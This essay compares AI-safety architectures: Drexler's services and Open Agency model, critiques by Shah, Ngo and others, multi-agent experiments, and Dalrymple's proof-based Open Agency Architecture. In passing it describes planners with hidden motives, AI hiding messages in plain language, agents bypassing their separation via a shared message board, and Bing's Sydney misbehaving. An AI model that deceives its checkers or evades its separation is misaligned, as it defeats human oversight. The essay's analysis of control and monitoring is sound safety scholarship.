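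The concession makes timing important, because Drexler's plan to build strong defences first needs a period of "unopposed preparation", in which people have superintelligent services and no AGI agents. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing participant in these debates, asked in the comments on Shah's summary where that period would come from. Since strategic planning would be one of the services, he argued, somebody could connect a planning service to one that carries out plans, give the pair access to the internet, and have an agent almost at once.

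Shah did not think that Drexler would count this as an AGI agent, because nobody had trained the combination to pursue one long-term goal, and a person could still read the plan. He also thought AGI agents might be delayed, because the training methods of 2019 produced systems that looked only a limited distance ahead, and he did not see how to get very long-term planning out of them. The only route that seemed concrete to him was to train an agent by trial and error in a very complex environment where doing well requires long plans, and he thought the report had said too little about that possibility. Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, noted that Drexler's analysis also depended on responsible organisations getting powerful services well ahead of everybody else, and called this one of its weakest parts.

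People tried Dai's experiment as soon as they had the parts. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a programmer published Auto-GPT, which had the model break a goal into steps, carry them out, search the web and decide what to do next. Connecting the parts was as easy as Dai had said, but Auto-GPT often got stuck repeating the same steps, so Shah was right that something was missing. Developers then supplied much of what was missing in the way Shah had described, by training models through trial and error on long tasks with software tools.

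METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. That is more than 250 times GPT-4's time horizon, after about three years.

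These are mostly software tasks with a clear test of success, and the models succeed at them only half the time. The results don't show that a model can run a company for ten years, but they are strong evidence against the idea that long-term planning would arrive late enough to leave a calm interval.

General agents also became products. During 2025 Anthropic began selling Claude Code, which reads, changes and runs software on a user's computer, and OpenAI released an agent that carries out assignments using a web browser and other tools. Customers have paid for agents that handle a wide range of tasks and work alone for hours, and Drexler's heading looks wrong about the value of both abilities. They have shown much less interest in an agent that chooses its own goals. In a sense that supports him, because the machine he said would have no compelling value was a self-modifying one with open-ended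 goals. Customers bought something between that machine and a set of narrow services, a middle ground he gave little attention.

Ngo thought that agents would eventually overtake services because they would have a more efficient internal structure and work harder at improving themselves. He did not want to rely on the world's governments to prevent anybody from building an agent. He also argued that researchers do more good by working on the more likely disaster, since cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes four and a half. Shah replied that the two kinds of research help in different futures, and that hardly anyone was working on services. When asked how likely the world was to coordinate well enough for services to contain agents, he said perhaps 5%, but added that he had made the number up.

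### Teams of agents

Many of the general agents now on sale can work as teams, which restores some of the division of labour that the instability argument predicted companies would abandon. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one such product. A lead agent plans how to answer the user's question and starts several subagents. These search different parts of the subject at the same time, each with its own working memory, and report back. On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 alone.

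The team also used far more computation, which Anthropic measures in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team about fifteen times as many. On a separate test of web research, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from using more tokens, with the division of labour being a convenient way to use them. Anthropic added that teams suit tasks with many independent parts, and that most programming is a poor fit because the agents would all need the same context.

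*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) makes a more controlled comparison between a single agent and four kinds of team: agents that work independently, agents that report to a coordinator, agents that discuss the problem as equals, and a mixture of the last two. Every arrangement had the same tools and used models with frozen weights, so any difference came from how the agents were organised.

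The results depended on the task. On financial analysis, where agents can look up different figures in parallel, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On Plancraft, a Minecraft planning test where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. Errors spread much further among independent agents than among agents with a coordinator. Adding agents also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the problems alone.

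These figures are imprecise because the samples were small. The researchers used 100 problems each for Plancraft, web research and office work, 50 for financial analysis, and only 20 from each of two programming tests, which were expensive to run. If an agent solves half of 100 problems, the margin of error on its success rate is about 10 percentage points, and with 20 problems it is about 22. The large losses on Plancraft are unlikely to be due to chance, but small gaps on the programming tests would be weak evidence of a real difference.

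Drexler defined a service by its client, but the experiments on scaling had mostly left the client out. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) criticizes earlier work for this and tests teams of agents in settings where both the user and the AI can act. It concludes that "the burden of proof lies with the multi-agent design". Teams may struggle in conversations with a client because what the client said to one agent may not reach another.

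The experiments support the claim that many tasks do not divide cleanly, and show that others divide very well. Drexler expected tasks that divide well to dominate, and Ngo expected the opposite. Shah's later view fits the evidence better than either. He came to expect that at any given time people would use structured systems for the hardest tasks. As data and computing power grew, integrated systems would take over those tasks, and people would move on to harder ones that again needed structure. On this account, services would persist, though the division of labour would keep changing. Shah would have predicted the finding that teams stop helping once a single agent is good enough.

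Making interfaces understandable to people seems to reduce efficiency less than Drexler's critics expected. The agents in these teams mostly send one another instructions and reports in ordinary language, which people can read. Language models learned from human writing, so plain language is a fairly efficient way for them to communicate. Developers might gain something by letting agents exchange vectors instead, and competition could push them to do so.

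The teams have only some of the benefits Drexler expected from services. As he expected, coordination is a job of its own, work passes between components with limited assignments, and someone can look at what passes between them. But the components don't have the limited abilities that he hoped would make each one safe. In Anthropic's team of research agents, the subagent that looks up one company's directors is a general model that could have planned the whole project. Its role comes from a paragraph of instructions that the lead agent wrote a few seconds earlier, whereas in Drexler's model engineers design the division of labour and test it in advance.

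The members of such a team are also closely related models, so they are poor candidates for the independent critics that his argument about collusion requires. Companies use teams because a team can search faster and hold more information than one agent, so the pressure for performance alone gives them little reason to choose critics from different developers, with different training.

Safety doesn't require dividing every task, however. On Plancraft, dividing the planning among several agents made the plans worse. Having another system inspect the finished plan would leave the planner's reasoning intact, and the only drawbacks would be the added work of inspection and the loss of any sound plans the inspector wrongly rejected. The instability argument is much weaker against a separate reviewer than against a separate service for every step.

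## Drexler's open agency model

In February 2023 Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, proposed a design that divides the work in a different place. One system may do all the thinking behind a plan, but other systems criticise it and carry it out, and people decide whether to adopt it. He called this arrangement an open agency and contrasted it with the unitary agent of the older picture. (David Dalrymple, who worked alongside him at Oxford, had given a similar name, the Open Agency Architecture, to a more formal design in December 2022.)

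Large language models had changed Drexler's picture of advanced AI. They looked more like AGI than anything else did, but he did not see them as agents that seek goals. A language model writes text in response to a prompt. It writes something else when run again with a different random number, and people discard most of what it produces. Drexler thought this made such models natural planners, since a company can ask one for fifty plans and keep only one.

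He compared the two arrangements on four points:

| | Unitary agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Sit inside the agent, and by default include seeking power | Reach the planning models as prompts, which yield varied plans |
| Plans | Sit inside the agent, perhaps unreadable and in effect secret | Compete for selection, with independent systems comparing them |
| Actions | Come from the agent itself, perhaps against opposition | Come in small steps from many agents with limited tasks |
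| Control | Sets people against a powerful system that may deceive them | Relies on independent monitoring, which guides changes to the plan |

Several familiar safety problems look easier in an open agency. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to defend it, but an open agency's goal is a piece of text, and people can change it by writing a different prompt. Plans have to take a form that other systems can follow, so they can't stay hidden in a network's internal signals. People also continue to direct and replace the systems, whereas they might get only one chance to set the goals of a dominant agent.

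Drexler wanted open agencies for work that combines many skills over a long period, such as building a factory, setting up a communication system or developing a drug. He thought a unitary agent could efficiently and without much trouble do tasks that one person can do alone by making quick decisions, such as playing a board game or driving a car.

### Developing a drug

Drexler only named these examples, but his model implies fairly clearly who decides what. Suppose a company wants a treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis.

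1. People set the goal. The head of research writes a prompt that asks for a pill and a first study in patients within four years, for £40 million. She attaches the records of two earlier projects as a guide.
2. Generative models propose 200 plans. Some adapt an existing antibiotic, and others attack an enzyme that the bacterium needs. The models decide what goes into each plan but have no say in which one goes ahead.
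3. Critics compare the plans. One estimates the danger to patients' livers, another checks the costs, and others look for claims that published studies contradict. They send the head of research the best eight, with their reasons.
4. People choose. She and her colleagues pick a plan, and the board releases £5 million for the first six months.
5. Systems with limited tasks carry out the first steps. One designs 300 molecules, and another books the laboratory tests. Each decides how to do its own job, which then ends.
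6. Monitors report. They had no part in the design work, and they compare the results with the plan's predictions. In the fifth month they warn that the most promising molecule damages the livers of rats.
7. The models revise the plan and people choose again. The results go into a new prompt, the models suggest a lower dose or a different molecule, and the company picks one or ends the project.

Later stages involve people from outside the company. A regulator and an ethics committee decide whether a trial may begin, and each patient decides whether to take part.

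If the critics narrow 200 plans to eight before the head of research reads them, whoever set the critics' standards has already made much of the decision. She can partly check the critics' work by reading a few rejected plans chosen at random.

Releasing the money in stages limits the damage from a bad choice. Suppose the plan has a fatal fault, and the monitors have an 80% chance of noticing it at the end of each £5 million stage. The company spends on average 5 / 0.8, or about £6 million, before it stops, instead of the full £40 million. Staged funding doesn't help with a fault that shows only at the end, or with a step that nobody can undo, such as giving patients a harmful drug.

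Drexler followed the post in March 2023 with *Role Architectures*, which calls limited stakes arguably the most crucial part of using AI safely. He wanted no single proposal, evaluation or action to matter too much, so that the arrangement could tolerate models that "usually do approximately what we want" and occasionally make serious mistakes. Researchers usually set a much higher standard for a superintelligent agent, which has to be right the first time.

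### One model in every role

In the tuberculosis project, one AI model could write the plans, criticise them in fresh sessions and book the laboratory tests. Drexler added a note clarifying that his open agency model describes roles and the relationships between them. Division of labour, he wrote, "does not imply division of competence", and large models of any ability could in principle fill any or all of the roles.

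The open agency model is a large change from 2019, when Drexler expected efficient development to remove abilities that a service did not need. In an open agency, the system that books laboratory tests may know enough chemistry to design a poison, so safety has to come from what each system receives, what it is allowed to do, and who decides what happens to its output.

Drexler could accept Ngo's point that reusing general abilities is cheaper than building many specialists. *Role Architectures* uses this point to argue for more roles, because a new role often needs only a new prompt. If a role needs extra training, the developer can spread the cost over many copies of the model, which an employer cannot do with staff. Repeating or double-checking a task uses computer time rather than paid labor.

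Ngo and Shah had also pointed to the success of end-to-end training, an example of what AI researchers call the "bitter lesson" that simple methods tend to beat elaborate designs. Drexler replied that the lesson is about how to build and train models, and doesn't show that every job should have a simple workflow. A universal model would still need different prompts for different jobs.

Ngo's example of the essay that one mind had to write also loses some of its force, because the planner can consider the whole problem and finish thinking before the handover. In a comment printed in *Open Thread 208*, on Scott Alexander's blog, Ngo described Drexler's main focus as modularity and said that he expected unified, non-modular AGIs. An open agency can use a unified model within a modular organisation.

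Others kept the older idea under the new name. *Open Agency Model can solve the AI regulation dilemma* (2023) proposes dedicating each service to one field, such as virology or macroeconomics, as a way to keep AI within the law without leaving it to a few companies. Unlike Drexler's version, this one limits what any one system knows, but it also brings back the difficulty of work that crosses fields.

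The open agency model does less to answer the rest of the 2019 criticism. Competition can still push people out of decisions, and someone can still build a dangerous agent. Drexler wrote that safety would require systems that collectively make catastrophic goals impossible to achieve. He thought this was possible without a world-dominating AI, but conceded that it might take more cooperation than people can easily manage.

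### Planners that finish and forget

As with the company run for ten years, no system has to hold the drug project's long-term goal. *Role Architectures* adds that proposing a long-term plan can be a short task. A model can write the tuberculosis plan in an hour and stop, and six months later a new session can write the next version. Drexler called a system used this way an episodic agent, which starts each task from the same fixed state, with no memory of the last one.

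Some work needs memory that lasts between sessions. Drexler accepted this for focused tasks, such as adding engineering designs to a library that later sessions use. He wanted the stored information in a form that people could audit, but thought this might make the systems less capable, and left open by how much.

In a footnote he described how memory could arise without anybody designing it, if a company releases a model that reads the internet, users post its answers online, and later sessions read them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around their separation more directly, by using a shared message board.

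Drexler called language models a best case for safety, because they offer strong abilities without goals of their own, and also a worst case, because they so easily take on the goals of a character. Their training text includes many stories in which AI tries to take over the world. Bing's chatbot had already shown the danger when its Sydney persona grossly misbehaved with members of the public. Drexler blamed this partly on the chatbot's role, since a public chatbot has to handle anything people type, while a model that critiques drug plans receives only those plans.

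Drexler's claim that language models have no goals applies best to models trained only to predict text. In another footnote, he warned that training on people's ratings could create strong and perhaps perverse preferences. Since then, developers have also trained models by trial and error on long tasks, so a planner's indifference to its own plans should be tested. His design depends less on that indifference if the critics that evaluate its plans are good.

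### What Drexler said he got right

In July 2023 Drexler reviewed most of the 2019 report and wrote a short verdict on each section. He thought its abstract model fitted reality quite well, even though the technology had turned out very differently from anything he had anticipated.

Drexler thought automated research was one of his ideas that had matched later developments. Language models were producing training text for other models and giving feedback that developers used in training, and none of this required a system to modify itself. The predictor of human approval he had described also existed, because an ordinary language model can predict that people would object to turning the world into paperclips. His separation of learning from performing held more strongly than he had claimed, since a model could learn a great deal about the world from text before it acted in it.

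Drexler had not foreseen that a single technology would translate, write programs and answer medical questions. He had argued in the report that a general agent would be more complex to build than a set of services. He later wrote that language models undercut this argument significantly, though not decisively, and that general agents might be easier to reach than he had thought. He also found language models "far from reassuring" on goals. Even if Bostrom's theses allow a very intelligent system to have a modest goal, a model that can play any character can play one that seeks power.

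Drexler concluded that general ability makes specialised roles easier to create. He replaced his picture of services as tiles covering a space of tasks with one of more stable patterns of delegation, like those in an open agency. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents would be more valuable or safer, and expected people who misuse AI to be the main threat.

A reader of the reassessment offered such an argument, saying that an agent that earns money without supervision is worth an enormous amount to its owner, even if it adds little to the productive economy. Drexler had reason to take this seriously, because he had thought in 2019 that people might well build open-ended money-making agents.

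The verdict on the 2019 model is also rather generous. If a service is anything an AI system does for a client, almost any useful AI will fit the model. Drexler skipped sections 26 to 37, which he said were outside his focus or too broad and forward-looking to summarise. They include section 27, on whether leaders would keep strategic decisions for themselves, one of the points that worried his critics most.

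### What readers objected to

A commenter on the February post gave some of the most detailed criticism, arguing that Drexler had caricatured unitary agents. The commenter said that any sensible general system would have several components and write out its plans, and that developers could give it a budget or a human gatekeeper. Language agents such as Auto-GPT support this argument. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe language agents as systems that repeatedly call a language model to pursue goals stored in a form people can read.

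The commenter is right that readable plans and budgets alone do not distinguish the two designs, but the designs still differ in who judges the plan. Auto-GPT wrote, approved and acted on its own plan, and its user could read along. In the tuberculosis project, the system that writes the plan cannot start the work.

The same commenter doubted that a readable plan is enough. A plan with clear steps might recommend a laboratory and give sound reasons of price and quality, when the model actually chose it because its computers are easy to break into. The commenter wanted researchers to examine the model's internal activity while it wrote the plan, whatever the design.

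In the discussion of *Role Architectures*, a reader expected AI systems to start hiding messages in ordinary language. Drexler agreed that using human language does not guarantee that people can understand the messages, and he thought it unwise to rely on AI interpreters. But he distinguished a proposal from the process that produces it. Models that design molecules may have to exchange data that nobody can read, just as human engineers cannot work in words alone. The resulting plan still calls for concrete actions, and evaluators can prefer plans whose explanations survive scrutiny.

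This lets the critics check whether the plan needs that laboratory and have another model look for alternatives. If several laboratories are equally good, choosing among them at random would defeat the hidden purpose even if nobody discovered it. But a critic that shares the planner's weaknesses, or cooperates with it, may never check. Examining the planner's internal activity would help, and an open agency does not rule it out.

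Another commenter thought that choosing among plans contributes little, because picking one plan out of *N* conveys at most log₂ *N* bits about what a person wants. Even if people could read four billion plans, their choice would convey about 32 bits, or four bytes, while a plan for an advanced task contains thousands of bytes. The commenter suggested comparing two plans at a time and generating new ones after each answer. Someone who reads 200 plans conveys under 8 bits by picking one, but 100 bits by judging 100 successive pairs.

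The arithmetic is correct. People specify very little by selection, so most of a good plan has to come from the model and the prompt. Drexler's revision step already lets people respond to a plan, and a paragraph of comments conveys far more information than either method. Selection is more useful for refusing a plan, since turning down a trial that would endanger patients takes only one bit.

Readers also worried about cost and speed. A commenter who defended the model guessed that checking each answer with many other models would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware. He thought this worthwhile wherever the user would be held responsible for bad results. If the computing for a drug plan costs £20, a twentyfold increase brings it to £400, which is small next to a £5 million stage. The same increase would probably ruin a business whose chatbot answers questions for a penny each.

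The open agency model is harder to defend on speed. One reader doubted that an open agency could act fast enough to defeat a hostile AGI, and a defender of the model replied that AI models could do the evaluation, so it would run in real time. The reader, who had assumed that people would take part in each decision, dropped the objection. But *Role Architectures*, published the following month, states that in an open agency "choice is a human function", so the defender's version gained its speed by leaving out people who are part of the model.

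A day's deliberation adds only about half a per cent to a six-month stage of the tuberculosis project, but delay could be decisive in a cyberattack that lasts minutes. For this reason, a commenter on the July reassessment wanted friendly unitary agents as guardians. Drexler has argued since 2019 that people should choose strategies in advance and build strong defences before an enemy exists, which leaves the fast responses to systems with limited tasks.

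The thread left one objection largely unanswered. A reader argued that even if every component behaves well, the whole may drift towards something nobody wants, such as an ever larger budget. Another pointed to corporations and ant colonies, which have many parts but whose goals are hard to change. The defender answered that any system that lies leaves a record and risks losing its job, but the objection was not about lying. For example, managers at the drug company may keep the critics whose favoured projects win more funding, and after ten years the remaining critics may favour projects that never end. Drexler's monitors compare each project with its own plan, so somebody would also have to review the portfolio as a whole.

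### Agents that plan, act and review

Drexler presented the open agency as an extension of what people already did with AI. For example, a traveller asks for several itineraries, picks one, and has the software book it. In a footnote, he described agents built from language models as opaque and unitary, and perhaps not the best starting point for safe AI. Companies started with such agents anyway, partly because they were easy to build. A reader of *Role Architectures* observed that one developer could turn a language model into an agent with a short program.

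The AI products of 2026 follow the outline of Drexler's cycle. Claude Code, for example, plans a change to a program, makes it, runs tests and revises its work. The automated monitor that checks each action of Anthropic's internal agents comes closest to Drexler's model, because it is separate from the agents and can stop them.

These products give people less choice than Drexler wanted. Claude Code can show its plan and wait for approval, but it normally shows only one plan, without alternatives or an independent critique. Users can also let it proceed without asking. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent chooses the approach itself. In both, the system that wrote the plan also directs the work, often using notes from earlier sessions, so the planner does not end its task and lose its memory once the plan is written.

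The reviewers are also less independent than Drexler's model requires, since they often belong to the same model family as the planner. A second session can still catch a careless error because it starts without the first session's context.

A company could come closer to Drexler's design by asking models from three developers for a plan and having each criticise the other two plans. The limit is less the cost of computing than the attention of the person who has to read the results, and few people want to compare three plans for repairing a web page. Drexler meant his design for consequential work, so AI research is a better test of it. People at Anthropic and OpenAI still choose the research directions, as his model requires, but each company mostly relies on its own models to check its own agents.

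## Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture

David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, described his Open Agency Architecture (OAA) in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a short post of December 2022 that he called an early draft. The design relies on mathematical proofs for much of the checking that Drexler left to critics. A proof holds even if the planner and its reviewers make the same mistakes, provided that a reliable program checks each step.

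Dalrymple wanted an AI system that could "ethically end the acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks worse than the existing ones. The acute risk period is the time when somebody could build an AI that kills everyone and nobody could reliably stop them. Ending it would take something very large, and he mentioned building infrastructure on a planetary scale. He thought of this as a stopgap. He would have preferred AI systems that people could trust as "virtuous moral agents", but feared somebody would build AGI before anyone learned how to make them.

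Drexler meant his model for consequential work of any kind, while Dalrymple had one project in mind, a system that rebuilds the world's defences. A drug company can abandon a bad plan after a £5 million stage, but people may not get a second attempt at such a system, which is a good reason to ask for a proof before it starts.

### Which design came first

Dalrymple's post appeared on 20 December 2022, before Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* on 22 February 2023, according to *Open Agency Architecture*, a dated list of posts on LessWrong. But in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (April 2023), the fullest explanation of Dalrymple's design, Kolly and Segerie wrote that the name came from Drexler's model, "along with many high-level ideas". Dalrymple proofread their text, so this is close to his own account.

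Dalrymple and Drexler overlapped at the Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler posted his revised argument about collusion in 2022, and Dalrymple called Drexler's arguments on the subject convincing when answering questions under his own post. LessWrong's wiki entry, *Open Agency Architecture*, credits the proposal to both men "among others". The formal world model, the safety specification and the proofs appear only in Dalrymple's version. In March 2024 he stopped using OAA as a proper name because his funded programme, Safeguarded AI, had largely replaced the draft.

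### Four stages

Suppose a group of governments wants a worldwide defence against engineered viruses, with air sensors, filters and emergency vaccine factories. Dalrymple did not use this example, but his design would divide the project as follows, where a policy is a rule that chooses each action based on what the system has observed so far.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Proof | Who decides |
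|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the problem | Scientific knowledge, data and people's wishes | A world model and a safety specification | None | People, who approve each part |
| Devise a plan | The world model and the specification | Several policies, each with a certificate | Each policy meets the specification with a stated probability, if the model is right | A bargaining formula, which picks one policy |
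| Examine the plan | The chosen policy and its certificate | Approval or rejection | None beyond the certificate | Stakeholders, by vote |
| Carry it out | The approved policy and sensor readings | Actions in the world | The certificate still applies if the model is right | The policy, until its time runs out or people withdraw it |

The stages separate learning about the world, planning and acting, which a single agent does together. Dalrymple pointed to MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and plans with it. He noted that MuZero could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go, so training one network end to end does not always give the strongest result.

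### Modelling the world and what people want

AI services called modellers would write the world model, an explicit mathematical description of how actions lead to outcomes. Kolly and Segerie expected the modellers to be language models close to AGI. They would turn existing science into formal statements, and human experts would check them line by line, much as programmers review code. A version-control system would record who had approved each change and where experts agreed to disagree. Some modellers would look for sequences of events that the model allows but that would astonish an expert, since these often point to a mistake.

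The model would work at several scales. It would include chemistry only where something depends on it, such as where a robot is running a chemical experiment.

It would also have to represent ignorance honestly. Suppose that nobody knows how well the air sensors detect a new virus, only that the chance is somewhere between 60% and 90%. Ordinary probability theory asks the modeller to say how likely each value in that range is. Dalrymple wanted to keep the whole range, using what mathematicians call a credal set, a set of probability distributions with no weights attached to them. He drew on infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author had developed. The system then judges a policy π by its worst result across the set *M* of admissible models:

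guarantee(π) = min over *P* in *M* of *P*(safe | π)

Judging plans by their worst case instead of their average can reverse their ranking. For example, plan A might be safe with probability 0.99 in every model, while plan B is safe with probability 0.999 in every model except one, which describes how the filters might fail and gives plan B a probability of 0.4. A planner that averages over the models and gives that one a weight of 1% scores plan B at about 0.993 and prefers it. Dalrymple's rule uses the worst case, so it scores plan B at 0.4 and prefers plan A.

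Other AI services, called elicitors, would help people state their wishes in the model's formal language. Some elicitors would search for outcomes that satisfy every stated wish but that people would still hate. The resulting safety specification gives every possible course of events several scores, each of which is zero at best and falls as things go wrong. For example, one score might be minus the number of people injured by the system's own actions.

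Dalrymple wanted a property strong enough to rule out killing everyone but much weaker than a full account of ethics and human values. Kolly and Segerie compare this to protecting a listener's hearing, which someone who knows nothing about music can do by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

He hoped to find such a property in boundaries. A person's skin separates the inside of the body from the outside, and a related mathematical concept, the Markov blanket, describes the layer through which a thing interacts with its surroundings. A rule against crossing people's boundaries forbids violence and could justify a defence against pandemics. The rule probably wouldn't cover curing cancer, since cancer grows inside the boundary and the system would have to cross it to intervene.

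A commenter on Dalrymple's post asked why anyone should write a formal specification, since people judge plans informally and are bad at reading formal statements of even a few hundred lines. Dalrymple replied that informal judgement is inconsistent, and that societies have reduced harm partly by writing laws that clearly define what nobody may do. He also cited Google's several billion lines of code, saying that at least three people had reviewed each line. But errors in a program usually show up when someone runs it, while a gap in a specification may go unnoticed until the system exploits it.

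### Finding a policy and proving it safe

The planning stage would use reinforcement learning inside the world model. Language models would supply starting points for the policies, which training would then improve. A simulator would search for the situations where the current policy does worst and add them to the training.

A verifier would then try to prove a bound on how well the policy meets the specification. One method Dalrymple had in mind is branch and bound. Suppose the pressure in a vaccine factory's tank must stay below 100 units for every outside temperature from 0 to 40 degrees. For the whole range, the verifier can guarantee only that pressure stays below 130, which is too high, so it splits the range in half. It can guarantee 90 from 0 to 20 degrees but only 115 from 20 to 40, so it splits the upper half again and gets 92 and 97. The three remaining ranges cover every temperature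 and all have bounds below 100, so the proof is complete.

AI can help by guessing which piece to split next. A bad or malicious guess wastes computing time, but it can't produce a false proof, because the arithmetic on each piece is the same whoever chose it. Dalrymple thought this left AI systems very little room to collude through their guesses. He had much less trust in arrangements that depend on the AI's judgement, especially debate between two superintelligent systems.

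The proof also addresses a problem in Drexler's 2019 argument, which could not rule out that a system trained on a bounded task had picked up some other goal. This kind of proof, called model checking, covers what the whole network does, so hidden motives don't matter if none of them can lead to forbidden behaviour. People need to understand the world model and the verifier, but not the network, because the verifier checks the policy. Dalrymple expected that people could follow a good model of the world but not the best policy for acting in it, just as they can know the rules of Go without being able to explain a champion program's moves.

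When several policies have certificates, a bargaining solver picks one. Dalrymple asked for a choice that can't be improved for one party without making another worse off, but did not specify a formula. One standard rule picks the policy with the largest product of the parties' gains. If policy X gives one bloc of countries a gain of 6 and another a gain of 1, while policy Y gives them 4 and 3, the products are 6 and 12, so the rule picks Y. If the first bloc has three times the weight of the second, the rule cubes the first bloc's gains, the products become 216 and 192, and it picks X.

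Someone therefore has to set the weights before the solver can start. Kolly and Segerie ask whether the parties should be countries, religions or generations, and how anyone would represent people not yet born. They say this replaces a technical solution with a political bargain.

### Approving the plan and carrying it out

Before the chosen policy takes effect, the stakeholders would receive reports on it and on what would probably happen without it. They would then vote, by weighted majority or by another rule that such a majority prefers. They could also have specialists attack the policy and examine its network. Dalrymple expected at least one party to insist on these checks, even though a sound proof would make them unnecessary.

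An approved policy would make high-level decisions and delegate tasks to narrow systems. In the virus defence, it might decide that an airport needs better filters, then specify rewards for one system to order them and another to install them. Each narrow system trains in a detailed simulation of its small part of the world, and its reward turns negative if it runs past its time limit. Kolly and Segerie quote a description of this as a "shutdown timer" rather than a shutdown button. Separate modules combine the sensor readings and estimate the state of the world before any system acts, which makes tampering harder but may reduce performance.

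It is unclear how long the top-level policy should run. Dalrymple's post suggests that the founding coalition might let it run for decades, while Kolly and Segerie give examples of a week for the top-level policy and about a minute for the narrow systems. As with the company run for ten years, a limit of decades does little to stop a system from gaining by making itself hard to replace, so the protection would have to come from the specification and the proof.

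Kolly and Segerie describe the arrangement as more like an international organisation than a single agent. The comparison fits the early stages, in which many people and services build the model, state the goals and approve the plan. But in the last stage one policy directs all the others, and they concede that it can function "almost like an AGI". People can delete the policy and start again, and they must keep that ability whatever the policy does.

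### Whether one compartment hides the whole problem

The sharpest objection to dividing up intelligence predates Dalrymple's post. *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (Soares, 2022) contains short dialogues with imaginary versions of other researchers, whom Soares warns he may be misrepresenting. The imaginary Eric proposes splitting AI into separate services. Soares replies that either the services will miss "the heart of intelligence" and be useless, or one of them will contain enough AGI to bring back the whole alignment problem. He adds that AI systems without such divisions would grow more capable and end the world before the divided ones could save it.

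Someone copied the first part of this answer into the thread under Dalrymple's post, as an objection that Soares might be expected to make. Soares had written it about Drexler's services in July 2022, five months before Dalrymple's design appeared. A second comment under Soares's name, which the language model GPT-3.5 had generated from samples of his criticism, called Dalrymple's proposal "really interesting". Drexler addressed his reply to "GTP-Nate", so he seems to have thought the model wrote both comments.

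Drexler answered that the objection mixes up two of his arguments, and said his case against collusion never assumed limited intelligence. His correction about his premises is fair, but it leaves open what happens inside a single very capable service, which was Soares's point.

Dalrymple answered more directly. He accepted that one compartment, the planning stage, would contain something like AGI, which people would keep on course with a formal specification and a proof. He also accepted that his design bypasses the central problem, if that problem is building a system to which humanity would happily defer forever.

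Another commenter thought the central problem was the more modest one of building a system that gains a lot of new understanding and does something impressive with it, without killing its makers. On that view, the danger begins in the first stage, when AI learns enough to write the world model. Dalrymple replied that the modellers would mostly organise science that people already had, and that superhuman ingenuity would be needed in the engineering, where the verifier checks the work.

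His reply puts the most dangerous search in the best-guarded stage, which is the design's main strength. The design is weaker on the modellers, which must be nearly as capable as AGI and which write the description of the world that every later proof depends on. A modeller with its own aims would not need to fool the verifier if it could get a false statement past the experts. The only safeguards at that point are the experts' review and the other AI systems that look for surprising behaviour in the model. Both are the kind of critic Drexler relied on.

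### Whether people can model the world well enough

Dalrymple called his assumption that such a model is possible the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis. Kolly and Segerie report that he thought building it would be one of the largest scientific projects in history, yet cheaper than the Large Hadron Collider. It would involve going through about two million scientific papers, of which only a handful matter a great deal. He thought the model could stop at quantum chemistry and leave out the deeper physics. The verifier would not certify an action that might interfere with experiments at a physics laboratory.

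That last argument works where the model represents uncertainty. The model assigns a wide range of possibilities to a region that scientists understand poorly, so the worst case there looks bad and the policy avoids it. The argument fails for anything nobody thought to include. If the model of the virus omits infection through water, the verifier will certify a defence that ignores water, and the proof will contain no error. Kolly and Segerie admit that infra-Bayesianism does not solve the problem of facts nobody has considered.

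Dalrymple wrote that if any of his hypotheses fails, people would find out before deployment, so the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is true of the hypothesis about proofs, because nothing would be deployed without a certificate. The claim is much less convincing if the world model leaves something out.

One reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's explanation found it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be as easy as building the collider. The reviewer also doubted that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory this way, a task they considered close to the minimum for a useful AI. Nobody had explained how the approach would handle household robots, or software that AI writes for people to run on their own computers.

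The proof methods also need to improve a great deal. By Kolly and Segerie's account, the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. Despite this rapid progress, researchers had managed proofs for systems that act over time only in simple settings such as Atari games. Most of the experts needed to review the design would also be unable to follow the mathematics, since Kosoy estimated that only three people in the world fully understood her theory.

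Kolly and Segerie also worried about time. They judged that the modellers would have to be more capable than an AI that can publish at a leading machine learning conference, which they took to be roughly the point where AI begins to improve itself. Developers would also have to stop building larger models for a year or more while the project ran. Dalrymple's timetable called for the companies to agree by 2028 at the latest and for an international consortium by 2029. About two years after the explanation was written, one of the two reviewed it and thought that coordination had been an even bigger obstacle than expected and that the plan would probably not be ready in time.

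### How to define mild optimisation

Even with a correct model, designers still have to decide how hard the policy should optimise. Mild optimisation means pursuing a goal without going to extremes. A system that accepts any plan that scores above a set threshold isn't necessarily mild, because a drastic plan may also score above it.

One commenter on Dalrymple's post restated part of his idea with a well-known test case, in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical cell by cell, on a plate and do nothing else of consequence. People would build a set of models of the world, then ask for a proof that the policy does this with high probability in every model in the set. The hope is that for any harmful trick, at least one model reveals it, so the trick fails the test. The set must leave out absurd possibilities, or no policy would pass.

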